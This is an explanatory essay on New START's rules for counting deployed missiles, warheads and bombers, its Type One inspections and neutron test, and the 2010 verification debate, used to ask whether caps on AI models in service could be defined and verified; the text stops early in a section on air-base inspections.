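# New START's counting rules for deployed and non-deployed weapons, and whether AI models in service could be limited the same way

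## The treaty, its three limits, and what serving an AI model means

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. It was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It mostly limited weapons that were ready for use, so a warhead on a missile in its silo counted but one in a storage bunker did not. A company can likewise keep an AI model as a file on a disk, where it does nothing, or load it onto computer chips, where it answers questions and carries out tasks. States worried about powerful AI could therefore try to limit the models in use and leave the stored files alone. Whether that would accomplish anything depends on what counts as a model in use and who could tell that a model was being used. New START is a useful precedent because its negotiators had to settle the same two points for missiles and bombers, and they wrote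 down their answers in detail.

### The treaty's dates

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It replaced the 1991 START treaty, which had expired the previous December, and the much looser Moscow Treaty of 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, both houses of the Russian parliament followed in January 2011, and the treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011. The two countries then had seven years to shrink their forces, so the numerical limits became binding on 5 February 2018. Both announced that they had met the limits.

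On 3 February 2021, the United States and Russia extended New START by five years, the maximum it allowed. Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending implementation. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to *New START at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group. Sobhan (2026) reported in *New START* that this left the two countries without limits on their nuclear stockpiles for the first time in decades. Nothing has replaced the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (December 2026) reports that the United States is still not negotiating with either Russia or China.

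### What counted under each limit

The treaty covered land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). A missile's launcher is a separate object, the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that holds and fires it. The front of each missile holds one or more reentry vehicles, cone-shaped shells that each protect a single warhead from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. The treaty also covered heavy bombers, which are long-range aircraft, but only those equipped for nuclear bombs or missiles. A bomber serves as both missile and launcher, so bombers were included in every limit.

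Article II of New START, whose long official title begins *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set three ceilings for each country:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, taken together
- 1,550 warheads counted on those missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

Within these ceilings each country could choose its own mix. When Obama and Medvedev set the goals for the talks in July 2009, they included only the first two ceilings. The negotiators added the third later, to keep either side from holding a large stock of empty launchers that it could fill quickly.

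The treaty's limits depend largely on the meaning of "deployed". A missile was deployed if it sat in or on a deployed launcher. A launcher was deployed if it contained a missile and was not used for testing, training or space launches. These definitions are circular, and the New Paradigms Forum's *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* criticizes the treaty for apparently never defining "deployed" on its own. The circularity caused few problems in practice, because the rule depended on whether there was physically a missile in the silo. According to a U.S. Department of Defense summary, the older START treaty treated launchers as if they nearly always held a missile, whereas New START's count depended on whether they did.

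A weapon's status could therefore change from one week to the next. If a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, missile and silo both became non-deployed, and the owner had five days to notify the other country, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's commentary for the Senate. Neither country kept nuclear arms on its bombers from day to day, so a bomber's status depended mainly on where it was rather than what it carried. A nuclear-equipped bomber counted as deployed unless it was a test aircraft or stood at a repair or production facility.

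The treaty also used "warhead" in a special sense, as a unit of account that did not always correspond to a nuclear explosive. Every reentry vehicle actually on board a missile counted as one warhead, and even conventional ones would have counted toward the 1,550 limit. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, although it normally carried none and could carry many. Inspectors could confirm a missile's count by visiting its base at short notice and counting the reentry vehicles.

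To see how the three ceilings worked together, suppose a country owns one silo holding a missile with a single warhead, one empty silo, one deployed bomber, and one warhead in storage.

| Item | Toward 700 | Toward 1,550 | Toward 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo holding a missile with one warhead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty silo | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deployed bomber | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warhead in storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
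| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The loaded silo produces three entries because the missile counts in the first column, the reentry vehicle in the second, and the silo itself in the third. The stored warhead produces none. A spare missile in a warehouse wouldn't produce any either, though its owner would have had to report where it was.

Suppose the country now rearranges its weapons. If technicians fit the stored warhead to the missile already in its silo, the totals become 2, 3 and 3, because one more warhead counts. If they instead fit it to a spare missile and lower that missile into the empty silo, the totals become 3, 3 and 3. The last total doesn't change because the silo already counted when it was empty. If, starting again from the original force, the bomber flies to a repair facility, the totals drop to 1, 1 and 3, although the country still owns the same weapons. The first two columns cover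 only what is ready for use. The third also includes launchers and bombers that could become ready, but no warheads.

The ceilings are hard to interpret without these rules. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads is 74 percent below START's 6,000, but some of that drop comes from a change in how warheads are counted. START's parties gave each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, usually the most that the type had carried in tests, and multiplied by the number of missiles. A missile with a listed number of ten that carried only four would have counted as ten under START and as four under New START. A limit on AI models would raise the same problem, since a cap of 100 has no clear meaning until the parties agree on what counts as one.

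### Models on disk and models at work

A present-day AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A developer trains the model by running a long computation that adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and can then save them as a file. The file does nothing until an operator loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, which are specialized chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units). The accelerators do the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to turn a request into an answer. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

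A copy of a model is one complete set of its weights loaded on accelerators. A large model may need several accelerators per copy, and each copy can handle many requests at once. A popular service runs many copies in parallel.

A stored model's weights are on disk and not loaded for use. A served model is loaded on accelerators and answering requests, whether those come from the public, the developer's own engineers, or automated software inside the company.

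Calling a served model "deployed" would match the treaty's language, but people who write about AI often use the word to mean "released", that is, available to customers. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, lets its own researchers use it from April, and opens it to the public in July. In October it withdraws the public version but keeps the model running for its researchers. If "deployed" means released, the model was deployed from July to October. If it means loaded and working, as a missile in a silo is ready to work, the model has been deployed since April and still is. The two meanings differ over the months when the model is used only inside the company, where outsiders can't see it.

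A developer can also release a model without serving it. It may publish the weights for anyone to download and never run a copy for customers. Other people may be serving the model without the developer's knowledge. The term "served" avoids the confusion because it refers only to what the chips are running.

Accelerators resemble launchers in that a stored model, like a stored warhead, has to be loaded before it can do anything. But when technicians move a warhead from a bunker to a missile, the bunker has one warhead fewer. When an operator loads a model, the file stays on the disk, and the operator can load it again on other chips. A single stored file can supply as many copies as there are accelerators to hold them, so the number of stored models would be a poor measure of how much AI their owner could put to work.

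It is also less clear what unit a cap on AI models would use. One data center might run 200 copies of a single model while another runs one copy each of three models. The first would count for far more under a cap on copies, but the second would count for more under a cap on served models. New START needed three separate ceilings to deal with a similar difficulty, even though the weapons it counted were more stable than models in service.

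Missiles and launchers also became subject to the treaty at moments an outsider had some chance of noticing. A new missile became subject to it when it first left the factory, a silo when workers first installed and closed its door, and a submarine's tubes when the submarine was launched. But loading a model's weights onto an accelerator does not change the outside of the data center, and a satellite photograph will not show which model is running there.

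### A cap on served models

Could states cap the AI models being served and leave stored ones alone, and could anyone check that they had done so?

There is a case for limiting only models in service, since a model on a disk harms nobody while it stays there. A promise not to possess one would also be very hard to verify, because the file is small and easy to copy. Serving a large model to many users takes accelerators, electricity and a building to house them, which are harder to hide. But a party that keeps its files can break the cap whenever it likes. Arms controllers call the time a party needs to go from compliance to an excess that matters "breakout time". The United States and Russia accepted that each could put stored warheads back on missiles, which takes work at missile silos and submarine bases. If an operator can load a stored model much faster than that, a cap that works for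 warheads may be nearly useless for models.

To check a cap on AI models in service, an inspector would need to establish which models are running in a declared data center, one that a party has reported under the agreement and opened to checks. The inspector would also need some assurance that the party is not serving other models at undeclared sites. New START's parties could compare each other's declarations with satellite images and inspectors' counts. An AI cap would apply to patterns in chip memory, which no inspector can count by looking.

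As far as the news coverage of autumn 2026 shows, no agreement in force caps AI models in service this way. The United States and China have come closest to a formal arrangement on AI between rivals. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, gave November as the deadline for a first meeting. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they favored "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump told NBC that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third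 Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would restrict how armed forces use AI models, but not how many they could serve.

In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) described in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The call is not binding, and testing models is different from limiting how many are in service. In the United States, the White House and several leading AI companies have issued a joint commitment on the companies' responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative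 Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as voluntary and as a path toward self-regulation.

Some lawyers and researchers think states could go further. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, want urgent work on international law for AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group from the US, China and elsewhere, are more guarded. Their *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* draws on past cooperation to explore the possibilities and limits of checking AI commitments between the two countries.

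## Warheads on missiles: counted as loaded and checked by inspectors

Satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, so they could not verify New START's limit of 1,550. A missile carries its reentry vehicles at the front, often under a shroud, and from above a missile with one looks much like the same missile with six. Negotiators have tried two methods of counting. START assigned an agreed number of warheads to each type of missile and applied it to every missile of that type. New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried and sent inspectors to check, which made its total more accurate but left the treaty much more dependent on inspections.

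### From fixed numbers to actual loads

In arms control, an "attribution rule" counts an item as carrying a fixed number of weapons, however many it actually carries. START's parties could set these numbers with some confidence because they watched each other's flight tests. A missile under test broadcasts data about its performance, known as telemetry, and START required both sides to leave nearly all of it unencrypted. By counting how often a missile released a mock warhead or simulated releasing one, each country could estimate the most warheads that type could carry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). The parties could then check the warhead total largely by counting missiles.

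START also allowed each side to inspect the reentry vehicles on the other's missiles ten times a year. The inspectors only had to establish that a missile carried no more than the number listed for its type. The host could shield the front end, so if a missile was listed at ten but carried four, inspectors might learn only that it carried no more than ten.

But START's totals became less accurate as both countries took warheads off their missiles. The last data exchange under START, in July 2009, listed the United States with more than 5,900 deployed warheads. The Pentagon put the number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010).

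The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no common counting rule and no inspections. It limited "operationally deployed" warheads but did not define the term, according to a comparison by the Arms Control Association, and each country used its own method to decide which of its warheads counted. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, told the Senate that the Bush administration saw no need for detailed verification because the treaty only recorded cuts that each side had already announced. The treaty's ceiling was to apply only on 31 December 2012, so neither country could violate it before then. New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, before the ceiling took effect.

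New START required both countries to count the reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. The United States could put conventional warheads on its ballistic missiles, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but they would have counted toward its limit of 1,550 warheads. Counting them also meant that inspectors did not have to tell a conventional reentry vehicle from a nuclear one.

As an exception, non-nuclear objects did not count if the missile was declared to carry at least one nuclear reentry vehicle. These objects might be ballast or penetration aids (devices that help warheads get past missile defenses). According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the parties assumed that nobody would have a military reason to mix nuclear and conventional reentry vehicles on one missile. This exception gave countries a new way to cheat, by passing off a nuclear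 reentry vehicle as ballast, so the negotiators added a radiation test.

Counting actual loads prevented inflated totals, but it meant nobody could work out the warhead total from the number of missiles. Two missiles of the same type could carry different numbers of warheads, and a crew could change either load. A cap on AI models in service would involve the same choice. States could assign each data center a fixed number of copies based on its hardware, which outsiders might estimate, or count the copies actually loaded, which someone would have to check from inside.

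### A Type One inspection, step by step

New START had two kinds of inspection. Inspectors counted warheads during Type One inspections, which took place at bases for ICBMs, missile submarines and heavy bombers. Type Two inspections dealt mainly with non-deployed weapons. Each country could make ten Type One inspections a year and could visit no more than two facilities twice.

Twice a year, each country declared its total number of deployed warheads, the totals on its ICBMs and on its SLBMs, and the number at each missile and submarine base. The host had therefore committed to these numbers before inspectors arrived, but it did not have to give the number on each missile until they were at the base.

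To inspect a Russian silo base, the United States had to announce at least 32 hours ahead that a team was coming, but it did not have to name the base. Up to ten inspectors then flew to one of two agreed airports. Within four hours of landing, the team leader told the Russian escorts in writing which base the team would inspect.

Within an hour of that choice, Russia had to restrict activity at the base. Its crews could not open silo doors, take missiles away, or start installing or removing reentry vehicles. They also could not drive out any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold a missile. At a submarine base, the submarines had to stay within five kilometers of the coast and out of dry dock. Russia could make exceptions in an emergency, but the visiting team could then cancel the inspection.

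The escorts also had to tell the team how many of the base's missiles were present. If fewer than half of a base's deployed ICBMs were there, or fewer than 30 percent of a submarine base's deployed SLBMs, the team could pick another base or go home without using one of its ten inspections. Without this rule, a host could have defeated an inspection by keeping most of its missiles away.

Russia then had up to 24 hours to get the team to the base. There, the escorts held a briefing of no more than an hour and gave the team a list of the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile at the base. The team leader chose one missile to inspect only after seeing that list, so a host hiding overloaded missiles would have had to give a false number for each of them before knowing which missile the inspectors would choose.

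The inspectors next traveled to the silo and checked its coordinates with a satellite receiver to make sure it was the one they had chosen. They watched the door open from no more than 50 meters away, unless both sides agreed to a more distant spot with a clear view, and kept the silo's upper edge in sight. They could also check that no vehicle or container approaching the silo held reentry vehicles.

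Russian technicians could display the front section in the silo or take it to another site. If they moved it, some inspectors could look into the silo for up to three minutes each to confirm that the whole front section had come off. Others kept the transport vehicle in view. Before technicians removed the shroud at the new site, inspectors searched the room for hidden reentry vehicles and then watched or sealed the exits.

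The technicians then covered each reentry vehicle, which they could do out of the inspectors' sight because the design of a front section is secret. The covers could be hard, soft or a combination, as long as the inspectors could still count the reentry vehicles. Inspectors could look at the covers before the technicians fitted them and measure the ones with a fixed shape. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the front section from at most five meters away. Afterward the team could check the room again, in case someone had removed a reentry vehicle and left it there.

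The inspectors could not bring their own cameras to the warhead count. If something remained unclear, they could ask the host to photograph the object, and both governments kept the picture with the inspection report. The count had no time limit.

These steps let the visiting country learn how many reentry vehicles one missile carried while revealing very little about the missile's design. They also depended on the hardware being slow to change. Removing a reentry vehicle meant opening a silo and bringing in equipment, so a freeze that started within an hour left little time to hide anything. An inspector checking which models a data center was running would need a faster freeze, because an operator can stop a program without moving hardware.

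### The neutron test

If the inspectors saw an object that Russia had declared to be neither nuclear nor a reentry vehicle, Russia had to show that the object was non-nuclear. It could do so with a neutron detector, because plutonium gives off neutrons continuously and ballast does not.

The team first measured the natural background, since a detector registers some neutrons anywhere. It took the measurements in pairs, at least 50 meters from any missile. A high background could have hidden a weak source, so the team kept measuring, and moved to other places if necessary, until the average was 450 counts or less. It then used that average to calculate a comparison number.

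The inspectors chose a point on the object, and the detector took two more measurements from between seven centimeters and two meters away. If their average was no higher than the comparison number, the team recorded the object as non-nuclear. A higher result also went into the inspection report.

The technicians could take the object off the missile and carry it at least 50 meters away, or leave it in place among the reentry vehicles. If they left it in place, they could set up shields to block neutrons from the neighboring warheads, but they could not put a shield between the detector and the object.

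A host might fear that a foreign detector would record information about its warheads, and inspectors might fear that a detector supplied by the host had been built to miss them. Unless the two sides agreed otherwise, the inspectors used their own detector, which the host could examine and partly take apart beforehand. It then stayed in tamper-proof containers at the airport. Before each use, the inspectors tested it with a small radioactive source of known strength.

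### What ten inspections a year could catch

The inspections tested whether each country had declared its warhead numbers honestly. The parties never meant to use them to calculate the total number of deployed warheads, and inspecting ten missiles a year is not enough to establish it.

Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 20 of them. If inspectors pick one missile at random each time, each inspection has a 5 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile and a 95 percent chance of missing. The chance of missing ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so ten inspections have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile.

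The same calculation gives quite different results for smaller and larger schemes, and for schemes that last more than a year.

| Overloaded missiles out of 400 | One inspection | Ten inspections (one year) | Thirty inspections (three years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 40 | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 94% | more than 99% |

A country could therefore overload four missiles with little risk of discovery in any one year, but it would gain few warheads. If it overloaded a quarter of its missiles, inspectors would probably find out within the year.

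This calculation assumes that inspectors picked from all 400 missiles at once, but they actually chose a base first and then a missile at that base. Suppose there are ten bases with 40 missiles each, and inspectors check one missile at each base. If each base has two overloaded missiles, the chance of finding at least one is still about 40 percent. If all 20 are at the same base, the chance rises to 50 percent, because inspectors are certain to visit that base and half of its missiles are overloaded.

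Bases of different sizes can make cheating easier. If one base has 130 missiles and the other nine have 30 each, a country could hide all 20 overloaded missiles at the large one. One visit there would have only a 15 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile, and two visits, the most the treaty allowed, would raise the chance to 28 percent.

Other features of the treaty reduced the odds. Inspections of bomber bases counted against the same quota of ten, and inspectors could not open a missile on a submarine that was at sea. The calculation also assumes that the team always counts correctly.

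An inspection can deter cheating even if it will probably miss it. If the chance of discovery is 40 percent, cheating leaves a government worse off on average when the harm from being caught is more than one and a half times the gain from getting away with it. A few dozen extra warheads are worth little to a country that already has about 1,550, while discovery could end the treaty and lead the other side to add warheads too. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary at the negotiations, told senators in July 2010 that each side would know the other was well placed to find discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

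Finding more reentry vehicles on a missile than Russia had declared would not have proved that Russia had more than 1,550 deployed warheads, because the treaty set no limit on the load of any one missile. If American inspectors had found five reentry vehicles on a missile declared to carry four, they would have known that the declaration was false, but they would not have known how many other declared numbers were also false.

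### The argument over the inspections in 2010

In June 2010, while the Senate was considering the treaty, a working group set up by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, attacked these arrangements in *New START: Potemkin Village Verification*. The group argued that inspections should become stricter as arsenals shrink, because each hidden warhead then matters more. New START had instead cut the yearly number of inspections from 28 to 18. The group concluded that the system was "not sufficient to detect large-scale cheating".

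The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group that works on nuclear weapons, replied in effect that Heritage was wrong to compare the number of inspections, because one Type One inspection checked both a base's weapons and the warheads on a missile, which had required two inspections under START. If each of the ten Type One inspections counts as two, the total is again 28. There were also fewer places to inspect, about 35 in Russia compared with about 70 across the former Soviet Union under START. The Union of Concerned Scientists expected the United States to verify Russian compliance with as much confidence as before.

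Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top US military officer, made a similar case, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes him as saying that there would be almost twice as many inspections per facility each year. That is true only if Type One inspections count double. If each visit counts once, the rate rose by a little more than a quarter, from 0.40 to 0.51 per facility.

START allowed ten reentry vehicle inspections a year and New START allowed ten Type One inspections, so the drop in total inspections from 28 to 18 did not by itself reduce inspections of warheads on missiles. Fewer were available for missiles only when inspectors used some of the ten at bomber bases. Each missile inspection also gave them better information, because they now checked the missile's actual load.

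Some of Heritage's more specific complaints are stronger. START required the host to be ready for inspectors within nine hours of their naming a site, and New START allowed 24. Heritage saw this as extra time to hide things. The freeze still began within an hour, so a host that unloaded a missile in the extra time would have broken a second rule. But for most of a day no inspectors were there to check, and the United States would have had to rely on satellites.

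Heritage also worried about the covers. In 2005, the State Department had found that some Russian covers were too large for inspectors to be sure how many warheads were underneath, and New START set no maximum size. The treaty partly addressed this by letting inspectors see every cover beforehand and measure the rigid ones, but they could not measure soft covers.

Another objection was that inspectors could not choose a mobile missile for a warhead count while its launcher was at a maintenance facility. Heritage suggested that Russia might call entire bases maintenance facilities and put them off limits. This was speculation, since the treaty's database was still empty when Heritage wrote. Such labeling would also have been easy to notice, because the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required a map of every mobile missile base, with its maintenance facility marked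 separately from the areas where launchers were based.

The objection to the neutron test is harder to answer. Highly enriched uranium can also fuel a nuclear weapon but gives off far fewer neutrons than plutonium, so a uranium warhead presented as ballast might pass. The treaty did require Russia to satisfy the inspectors that an object was non-nuclear, but they would have had little basis for disputing the claim if the object passed the test on the agreed instrument.

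### Nine years of inspections, then none

Both countries used their inspection rights heavily. Each made all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had made nine of its ten Type One inspections and Russia had made seven, according to the department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

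By 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The quotas allowed 324 inspections over the first nine years, so the two sides appear to have used nearly all of them.

Inspections stopped at 328 in March 2020, when the two countries agreed to pause them because of COVID-19, and never resumed. Notifications continued and passed 25,000 by early 2023. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to send an inspection team. The next day Russia exempted all of its facilities from inspection. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the negotiators had meant them for rare cases, such as a natural disaster at a base. Russia argued that travel and visa restrictions kept its own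 inspectors from reaching the United States.

On 31 January 2023, the State Department reported that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections. The US government had previously said the treaty was still working. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department thought Russia had probably been under the 1,550-warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant.

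Three weeks later Vladimir Putin announced the suspension. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would not resume implementation unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks. Russia still promised to stay within the treaty's central limits, but on 28 February it stopped sending data and notifications. The United States responded by withholding its own data starting in March and its notifications starting in June.

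The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, shows the effect on American knowledge most clearly. The department could not certify that Russia was complying. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but it thought Russia had probably stayed close to 1,550 warheads for months at a time and might at some points have gone slightly over.

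A country close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads can exceed it through ordinary maintenance. If Russia had 1,548 and returned a missile with four warheads to its silo, it would have 1,552 until it removed another missile. Russia used to notify the United States of such movements, and U.S. inspectors received a recent list of the loads at particular bases. Satellites could still show silos and submarines, but they could not replace the notifications or the inspections. A cap on AI models in service would have the same weakness if inspections stopped.

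Americans disagreed about how much this mattered. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, called New START a failed agreement and wanted the United States to focus on helping defeat Russia in Ukraine. The State Department called the possible excess a serious compliance concern but did not find that Russia's violations threatened US national security interests. It also acknowledged that inspections and data exchanges would not have removed all doubt about the number of Russian warheads in 2024.

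The record fits parts of both predictions from 2010. For nine years inspectors did the work that the Union of Concerned Scientists had described, and the United States accused Russia of no violation. That does not refute Heritage, because the record would look the same if inspectors had missed cheating. Russia then stopped admitting inspectors, and the United States had no way to make it resume. Neither side had based its case on that possibility.

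## Bombers: counted as one warhead each

New START counted the warheads actually loaded on missiles. The same method would have given a total of zero for bombers, because neither the United States nor Russia routinely kept nuclear weapons aboard them. But both countries stored nuclear bombs and cruise missiles at or near their air bases, and crews could load them in a crisis. The negotiators therefore returned to an attribution rule like the one START had used for missiles, and counted each deployed bomber as one warhead.

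The count of one warhead was wrong for almost any particular bomber. Bombers ordinarily carried no nuclear weapons, but a fully loaded one could carry 16 to 20. The United States also stored some bombers at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, which had no nuclear weapons and no plans to receive any. Each of these still counted as one warhead because it met the treaty's definition of "deployed".

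### Why the number was low

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the rule as a balance between the fact that the bombers were empty and their ability to deliver the weapons stored nearby. It also justifies the low number on strategic grounds, because bombers are too slow for a first strike.

US officials regarded bombers as the least destabilizing part of a nuclear force because a bomber takes hours to arrive, its crew can turn around, and it has to get past air defenses, which START and New START did not limit. A ballistic missile can cross the world in about half an hour and cannot be recalled, so a government that fears such missiles could destroy its own weapons on the ground may feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. Steven Pifer (2010), in *New START: Good News for Arms Control*, wrote that the United States had sought favorable treatment for bombers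 for some 40 years.

This argument supports a low number but does not explain why the number was one. Pifer, a retired US diplomat, called the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and attributed it to bombers not normally carrying nuclear weapons, rather than to the older argument about stability.

START had also given bombers a discount, but a smaller one for those that carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The treaty text in the State Department's *START Treaty* set these numbers:

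| Type of bomber under START | Counted as | Could carry |
|---|---|---|
| US, equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 10 | up to 20 |
| Soviet, equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 8 | up to 16 |
| Either country's, equipped only for other nuclear weapons | 1 | 16 or more |

The discounts for cruise-missile bombers applied only to the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet aircraft. Each additional bomber counted as the largest number of cruise missiles its version was equipped to carry, so an extra B-52H would have counted as 20. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, this was a compromise to ease Soviet worries that the basic rule undercounted American cruise missiles. Even so, up to 1,500 American weapons (150 bombers with ten uncounted missiles each) and 1,440 Soviet ones (180 with eight each) could go uncounted.

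The Moscow Treaty had no common counting rule. The United States counted weapons on bombers and in storage at bomber bases. Russia counted no bomber weapons, not even those stored at its bases, because none were loaded on the aircraft.

In the New START talks, the United States wanted to count the actual weapons at bomber bases. Inspectors would have had to enter the storage bunkers to check such a count, and Russia refused, according to US officials cited by Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) suggested that Russia might have objected to any inspections at its bomber bases, or wanted to keep treating stored bomber weapons as not deployed. The treaty let inspectors onto the bases but not into the bunkers, so Russia probably did not object to all inspections there.

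### Sixty bombers, six totals

Sixty bombers counted as 60 warheads under New START. If each could carry 16 to 20 weapons, together they could carry 960 to 1,200.

Christopher Ford (2010), in *The “New START” Agreement*, calculated a more exact figure for the American fleet. The United States then had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s, which could carry 20 weapons each, and 16 B-2s, which could carry 16 each. Together they could carry 1,136 weapons (880 plus 256).

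Suppose the bombers in this fleet carry no weapons on an ordinary day and their bases store 300 nuclear weapons. The total then depends on the counting method.

| Method | Warheads counted |
|---|---|
| Weapons actually on board | 0 |
| Moscow Treaty, Russia's method | 0 |
| New START | 60 |
| Moscow Treaty, US method | 300 |
| START | 456 |
| Most the bombers could carry | 1,136 |

The START figure of 456 assumes that all 44 B-52s were equipped for cruise missiles, and so counted as ten warheads each, and that none of the 16 B-2s were, so they counted as one each. New START counted each of these bombers as one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that this rule was not a fundamental departure from START's, which is true for the B-2s but not for B-52s equipped for cruise missiles.

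### The "fake" counting rule

The US government fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* put the new warhead limit 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's. Kristensen replied in March 2010 that New START lowered the limit but not the number of warheads, because of what he called a "fake" counting rule.

His example was the Russian base at Engels, near Saratov, where 36 bombers would count as 36 weapons even if the base held hundreds. He estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, including weapons at bomber bases, and that New START would count only 1,650 of them. For Russia, he estimated that it would count 1,740 of 2,600. By his estimates, the rule left out about 1,310 weapons across the two countries, more than all the other nuclear-armed countries combined had at the time.

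Kristensen also pointed out that a country could use the warhead allowance it saved on bombers for missiles, because New START had no separate limit for each kind of weapon. He asked why the negotiators had not counted each bomber as ten warheads, as in START, or as twelve, which he gave as the middle of the range that American and Russian bombers could carry. Counting 60 bombers at twelve each would have used 720 of the 1,550 allowed warheads and left 830 for missiles, while counting them at one each left 1,490. The discount for slow bombers made room for 660 more warheads on fast missiles, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that it favored stability.

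Ford, a former State Department official, was answering news reports that the treaty would cut arsenals by a third. He noted that the Moscow Treaty had set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. The new limit was 30 percent below the top of that range but less than 9 percent below the bottom. A country already near 1,700 would have to remove only about 150 warheads.

Once he included bombers, Ford doubted the treaty required any reduction. If the United States put one warhead on each of its 450 ICBMs and 336 SLBMs and filled its bombers, it would have 1,922 warheads ready for use, which is more than 1,700.

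Ford's example uses 846 missiles and bombers, but New START allowed only 700 deployed ones. A force within the limits supports his point even better. A country with 60 bombers could have 640 missiles carrying 1,490 warheads, for an official total of 1,550. If it filled the bombers with 1,136 weapons, it would have 2,626 on its missiles and bombers, well above even the Moscow Treaty's upper limit.

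Neither critic opposed the treaty on these grounds. Kristensen urged both countries to ratify it quickly so that they could negotiate deeper cuts. Ford said he was not complaining, and agreed with the Obama administration that bombers were not much of a worry.

### Did the rule hide an increase?

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that New START counted too many weapons if "deployed" meant on board, because it assigned a warhead to each empty bomber, but too few if the term included weapons stored at active bases. The Center added that American satellites could still track the number of Russian bombers, and that over 15 years under START the United States had learned a good deal about what those bombers could carry.

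This is a fair answer to the charge that the rule was dishonest, since the treaty stated it openly and both countries used it, but it does not address Kristensen's point about missiles. The Center also claimed that any advantage lay with the United States because it had more nuclear-capable bombers, which is doubtful. Ford listed 60 American bombers and 79 Russian ones, although the Russian figure used START's counting rules and dated from 2008. Kristensen estimated that about 860 Russian weapons went uncounted, compared with 450 American ones.

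The rule greatly reduced the cuts that the treaty required, though it did not conceal a buildup, since the weapons in Kristensen's estimate already existed. By his figures, if weapons at bomber bases had counted, the United States would have had to go from 2,100 warheads to 1,550, a cut of 550. Under the rule, it started at 1,650 and had to cut 100. Russia's required cut fell from 1,050 to 190.

The rule also left room for more weapons at bomber bases. To stay within the Moscow Treaty, the United States had moved many bombs and cruise missiles from its bomber bases to central storage. Under New START it could have moved them all back without adding to its total, and Russia could have filled its own bunkers too. Kristensen said the United States no longer had the same incentive to limit its bomber weapons, though he did not predict that either country would increase the number at its bases.

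### What inspectors could check at an air base

At the start of a Type One inspection of an air base, the host had to keep its bombers there and stop any work on loading or unloading weapons, a freeze like the one at missile bases. The inspectors could go elsewhere if fewer than 70 percent of the base's deployed bombers were present, and the host had to say where the missing ones were.

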